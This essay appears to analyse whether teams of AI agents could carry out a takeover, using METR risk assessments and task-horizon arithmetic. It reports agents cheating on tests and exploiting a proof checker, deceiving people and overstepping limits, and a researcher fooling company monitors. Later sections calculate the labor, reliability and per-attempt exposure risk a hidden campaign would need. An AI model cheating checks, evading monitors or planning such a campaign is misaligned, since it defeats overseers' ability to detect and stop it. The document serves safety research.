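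The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and only programming problems, so this doesn't show that Claude would be honest elsewhere. But it suggests that a conspiracy needing several different models could include one that refuses, a problem that a conspiracy of copies might not have.

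Agents in one group can also take opposite sides. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs and shared the ones that a checking program had accepted. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a flaw in the checker, and others learned to exploit it from the shared proofs. About 24% of the agents warned their peers and filed complaints, according to the technology site tbreak, but they had no means of stopping the cheating. Complaints like these could expose a secret campaign if a person read them.

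### Could agents hide from an investigation?

Cheating on a test is very different from running a secret operation. Before the July break-in, METR assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

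METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents could not have hidden a sizable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and predicting opponents' actions than at easily checked software work. A hidden planner would need all three of those weaker skills, and adding more workers would not provide them.

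METR also found that agents often deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of none that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. This is some evidence against a lasting hostile aim in early 2026, but companies could withdraw from the assessment without public notice and could remove private information from the report. METR also expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. The models in the July break-in were newer than those METR had assessed.

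One of METR's tests bears on whether a planner could keep a secret. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that with access they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a company that monitored this reasoning could see much of what the researcher had kept private.

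## How long a task must a single agent manage before a takeover is possible?

Monitoring matters less if agents aren't yet capable of a takeover. In August 2025, METR concluded that further gradual development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to produce AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as productive or otherwise sets off a rapid rise in AI abilities. It reached the same conclusion about "rogue replication", in which agents get the resources to run independently and keep them despite attempts to shut them down. METR considers a takeover unlikely as long as AI systems can do neither.

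GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR supplemented that figure with an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and with OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

### METR's twenty hours

That November, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It also estimated that the horizons of OpenAI's models could plausibly reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To get this figure, METR projected past growth forward, allowed for OpenAI having models before it released them, and chose a value near the top of the resulting range. Most other ways of doing the calculation gave less than 20 hours, and METR thought even 20 hours was too short for either danger.

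METR's main reason was that agents did worse in real settings than on its tests. They could solve hard programming problems that took people an hour, yet made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. Rogue agents would also have to keep evading the police and fraud investigators. To become ten times as productive at research, people would have to spend less than a tenth of their former time on the work, and checking an AI's code in detail probably takes longer than that.

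METR considered a task length of 20 hours safe but didn't say what length would be dangerous. The best public models passed 20 hours during 2026, so METR's argument no longer rules out a takeover, though this doesn't show that one is possible. METR also tried two other scaffolds, which did worse than its own, but neither was a large team of agents sharing a project.

By June 2026, task horizons had become hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests more than any other public model METR had run in its standard scaffold. METR (2026) put the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR didn't trust any of these figures, so it relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model couldn't fully automate AI research.

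METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying three things other than task length: what incidents inside a company show about its models' aims, whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's progress.

### One week or one year?

Other estimates of the necessary horizon vary widely. Greenblatt thought AI with a decomposed horizon of about a week could speed up AI research a lot. But a researcher working on METR's time horizons wrote in 2025 that even a one-year horizon at 50% reliability would very likely not be enough to automate AI research. The researcher expected automation by the end of 2028, when 50% horizons might be about ten years and 80% horizons about three years.

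| Who and when | Measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2025 | 50% horizon on software tasks | Under 20 hours is too short for rogue replication or tenfold faster research |
| METR researcher, 2025 | 50% horizon | One year is very likely too short to automate AI research |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Consistent success | 80 hours might be enough for any project, if good records can replace understanding |
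| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Decomposed horizon | One week could speed up AI research a lot |

Greenblatt and the METR researcher may not disagree much, even though one week and one year differ by a factor of about 50. On work that divides well, a decomposed horizon of a week could correspond to an ordinary horizon of a year or more. They are also describing different outcomes, faster research for Greenblatt and full automation for the METR researcher.

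Full automation may be too high a threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that Anthropic's risk report overlooked the possibility of a large speedup before full automation. The pace of Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled by October 2026, when public models had time horizons of about a working week.

None of these answers is a threshold for takeover. Faster AI research could lead to agents capable of a takeover, but a coup or an alliance with people in power might require quite different abilities.

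### Could horizons become unlimited?

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will go from ten-year tasks to 160-year tasks in 14 months. Forecasters who discussed METR's first results in 2025 found this hard to believe, because it isn't clear what an agent that can do ten-year tasks would still have to learn. Going from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks requires many new skills, but going from one day to ten days probably requires fewer, and a person may need almost no skills for a ten-year project that they don't need for a one-year project. If agents learn skills at a steady rate, each doubling should take less time than the one before.

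In Greenblatt's version of the argument, an agent that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes can continue indefinitely. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake an hour, and any mistake it fails to repair ruins the task. If it repairs half of them, its 50% horizon is 1.4 hours. If it repairs 80%, the horizon is 3.5 hours, at a 90% repair rate it is 7 hours, and at 100% there is no limit. If the repair rate rises by ten percentage points a year, the horizon grows by larger and larger factors until it becomes infinite. But if each new model halves the share of mistakes left unrepaired, the horizon doubles with each model, so it grows exponentially but never becomes infinite.

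Repairs also take time and cause new mistakes. If every hour of work, including repair work, produces one mistake, and each repair takes r hours, the job takes

1 / (1 − r)

times as long as it would without mistakes. Half-hour repairs double the time and 54-minute repairs multiply it by ten. If repairs take an hour, the agent never finishes. An agent below that limit could complete a project of any size, as long as repairs don't get slower as the project grows. In software they often do, because a fault is harder to find in 100,000 lines than in 1,000. Carlini's agents seem to have had this problem with their compiler, since their repairs kept breaking features that had worked.

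The data don't clearly show faster-than-exponential growth. According to METR, an exponential curve fits the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity on a definite date. But doubling times have shortened. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put them at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Later estimates have stayed close to 110 days.

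An infinite horizon might also reflect the limits of people more than the abilities of AI. One could rate a chess program by how much time a grandmaster would need per move to beat it. This rating would have risen steadily until shortly after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion, and then jumped to infinity, even if the programs kept improving at the same pace. Very long tasks pose a similar problem, because METR times only successful attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed. An AI that succeeded at half of all such tasks might already be better than almost anyone, even though its horizon was finite.

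The argument for unlimited horizons and the argument for dividing work both depend on the assumption that beyond a certain length, projects contain more pieces but no harder ones. Nobody works alone for 160 years, so a 160-year task must mean something like a year's work by 160 people. If the hardest piece of any project takes two months, including the planning, agents that can reliably do two-month pieces and hand them over do not need longer horizons. But if larger projects keep requiring harder plans, or ideas that take one person years to develop, agents will need longer horizons for them.

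### Why Kwa distrusts very long horizons

Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" in METR's January 2026 note. One problem is that most human work of that length involves other people. Another is that nobody has defined exactly which tasks such a horizon would cover, so two reasonable ways of extending the trend could give quite different results.

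Kwa also warns against assuming that an AI with a given horizon can do all tasks up to that length. Some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are damaging and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also may not halve the human labor. The AI might need help half as often, but each problem is likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

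Measuring high reliability would take an enormous amount of labor. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the test, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Having one person do each of 300 month-long tasks once would take 25 person-years. For year-long tasks it would take 300 person-years, as much labor as a large engineering project.

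So developers are unlikely to know an agent's 99% horizon for long tasks before they use the agent. They might have to estimate it from a curve fitted to shorter tasks, and the usual curves give very different estimates far from the 50% point.

### One project, several thresholds

Suppose a takeover would take 300 person-years, or 600,000 working hours, split into pieces of equal length. After each piece, a perfect check shows whether the agent succeeded, and the agents try again if it didn't. Assume an agent's failure rate is constant during a task. If the agent's 50% horizon is as long as one piece, each piece takes two attempts on average, so the project takes 600 person-years of labor. The third column of this table gives the horizon needed under these assumptions.

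| Length of each piece | Number of pieces | With perfect checks | If each piece takes ten times as long | With no checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 75,000 | 8 hours | 80 hours | 300 years |
| One month | 3,600 | 1 month | 10 months | 300 years |
| One year | 300 | 1 year | 10 years | 300 years |

The fourth column assumes that dividing the project multiplies the labor by ten because every piece takes ten times as long. That could happen if agents start each piece without an insider's knowledge, as METR's outside contractors did. But the extra labor might instead come from additional pieces, such as writing documentation and testing whether the parts fit together. There would then be 750,000 day-long pieces instead of 75,000, but the agents would still need a horizon of only eight hours. The 6,000 person-years of labor could be affordable if agents are cheap.

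In the last column, nobody can check any of the work and any mistake ruins the project. An agent then needs a 300-year horizon for an even chance of success, however long the pieces are, because dividing the work doesn't reduce the total time in which something could go wrong. METR's curve gives required horizons of more than 1,000 years.

Real projects can tolerate more mistakes than that. If only one mistake in a thousand is fatal, the horizon an agent needs falls from 300 years to 15 working weeks. If agents can instead check 99% of the work perfectly, but any mistake in the remaining 1% is fatal, they need a horizon of three years. A small amount of work that can't be checked may therefore matter more than the length of the other pieces.

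Extra attempts can partly make up for a short horizon. An agent with a 40-hour horizon, roughly that of the best public models in late 2026, would need about 18 attempts per month-long piece, or 5,400 person-years for the whole project. It would need about a quadrillion attempts for a year-long piece. On METR's curve, it would need only about 4 attempts for a month-long piece and 30 for a year-long one. Current tests can't establish which estimate is more accurate for year-long tasks. Both sets of estimates also assume that repeated attempts fail independently, but failures by copies of the same model are often correlated.

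### What a threshold would have to specify

A statement such as "agents need a one-month horizon" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how often the agents must succeed. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 80% horizon was about half an hour, less than a fifth of the 50% horizon. A 50% success rate may be enough for writing code, which agents can test and rewrite, but it isn't enough for an act they can attempt only once.

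An answer also has to give a labor budget. If each piece of the work takes a month and the failure rate is constant, agents that can make two attempts per piece need a one-month horizon, while agents that can make ten need a horizon of only about 50 hours. The cheaper and more numerous the agents are, the shorter the horizon they need, as long as they can recognize a success.

Whether they can recognize one depends on how easily they can check the work. The threshold should come with assumptions about what share of the work they can check, how many bad pieces get past the checks, and how much damage those pieces do. As the example shows, changing these assumptions can move the answer from hours to centuries.

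The length of each piece depends on the quality of handovers. If an agent needs two hours to read the notes before it can do eight hours of work, it has to manage a ten-hour task. A threshold for agents that start from scratch would therefore be wrong for agents whose scaffold gives each one a full copy of an earlier agent's working knowledge.

Finally, the threshold depends on how much exposure the campaign can survive. At two attempts per piece, month-long pieces require about 7,200 attempts. If each attempt could expose the campaign, the risk per attempt must be below about one in 10,400 for an even chance of staying hidden. The limit is one in 870 for year-long pieces and one in 216,000 for day-long pieces. Secrecy matters less if people can't stop the campaign after discovering it, but that requires agents that can withstand a deliberate effort to shut them down. In early 2026, METR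 didn't think agents could do this.

A complete threshold might be that agents can do month-long pieces of work half the time, check nearly everything, and continue from each other's notes within an hour or two. They would also need 600 person-years of available labor and a risk of exposure below one in 10,400 per attempt. Someone would still have to show that a takeover can be divided into such pieces.

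### Why a short horizon doesn't prove safety

The compiler project shows that a team of agents can finish a project too long for any one of them, since its agents had horizons well below METR's 20-hour figure. But they relied on good tests and on Carlini's help, so the project doesn't show that they could have carried out a takeover.

A horizon can also be short because the test forbids methods that an agent could use elsewhere. METR counts cheating as failure, which is sensible when it wants to know whether a model can do the assigned work. But an agent attempting a takeover wouldn't have to follow a test's rules, and some of the skills that GPT-5.6 Sol used to cheat, such as exploiting faults in software, could be useful to it. The figure of 270 hours would probably be too high for judging whether an agent could manage a takeover, because a model can score well on a programming task by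 finding hidden answers without being able to solve it, and a takeover has no hidden answers to find.

Some routes to a takeover don't require any agent to manage a long task. METR warned in 2025 that agents might sabotage AI companies or other institutions without being able to replicate on their own or greatly accelerate research, and that this sabotage could make a later takeover harder to prevent. Gradual disempowerment could happen while agents with short horizons keep doing the jobs that people give them.

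### Why a large number of agents doesn't prove danger

A million agents could do a great deal of divisible work, but having so many helps much less with a single long piece. If an agent's failure rate is constant, each doubling of the number of attempts adds only one 50% horizon to the length of the piece they can complete. With a 40-hour horizon and a perfect way to check results, a thousand attempts are enough for a piece of about 400 hours, a million for 800 hours, and a billion for 1,200 hours, or about seven working months. If the failure rate falls during a task, as in Ord's later model, a thousand attempts might be enough for an 11-month piece and a million for a three-year piece. In either case, the agents need a reliable way to find the one success among the failures.

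Identifying a correct result is much harder for ordinary professional work than for a proof or a program with good tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A company could run a thousand copies of such a model on a report, but someone would still have to decide which version was right. If the copies share a mistaken belief, as hundreds of agents did in the attack on Hugging Face, the most common answer could be wrong too.
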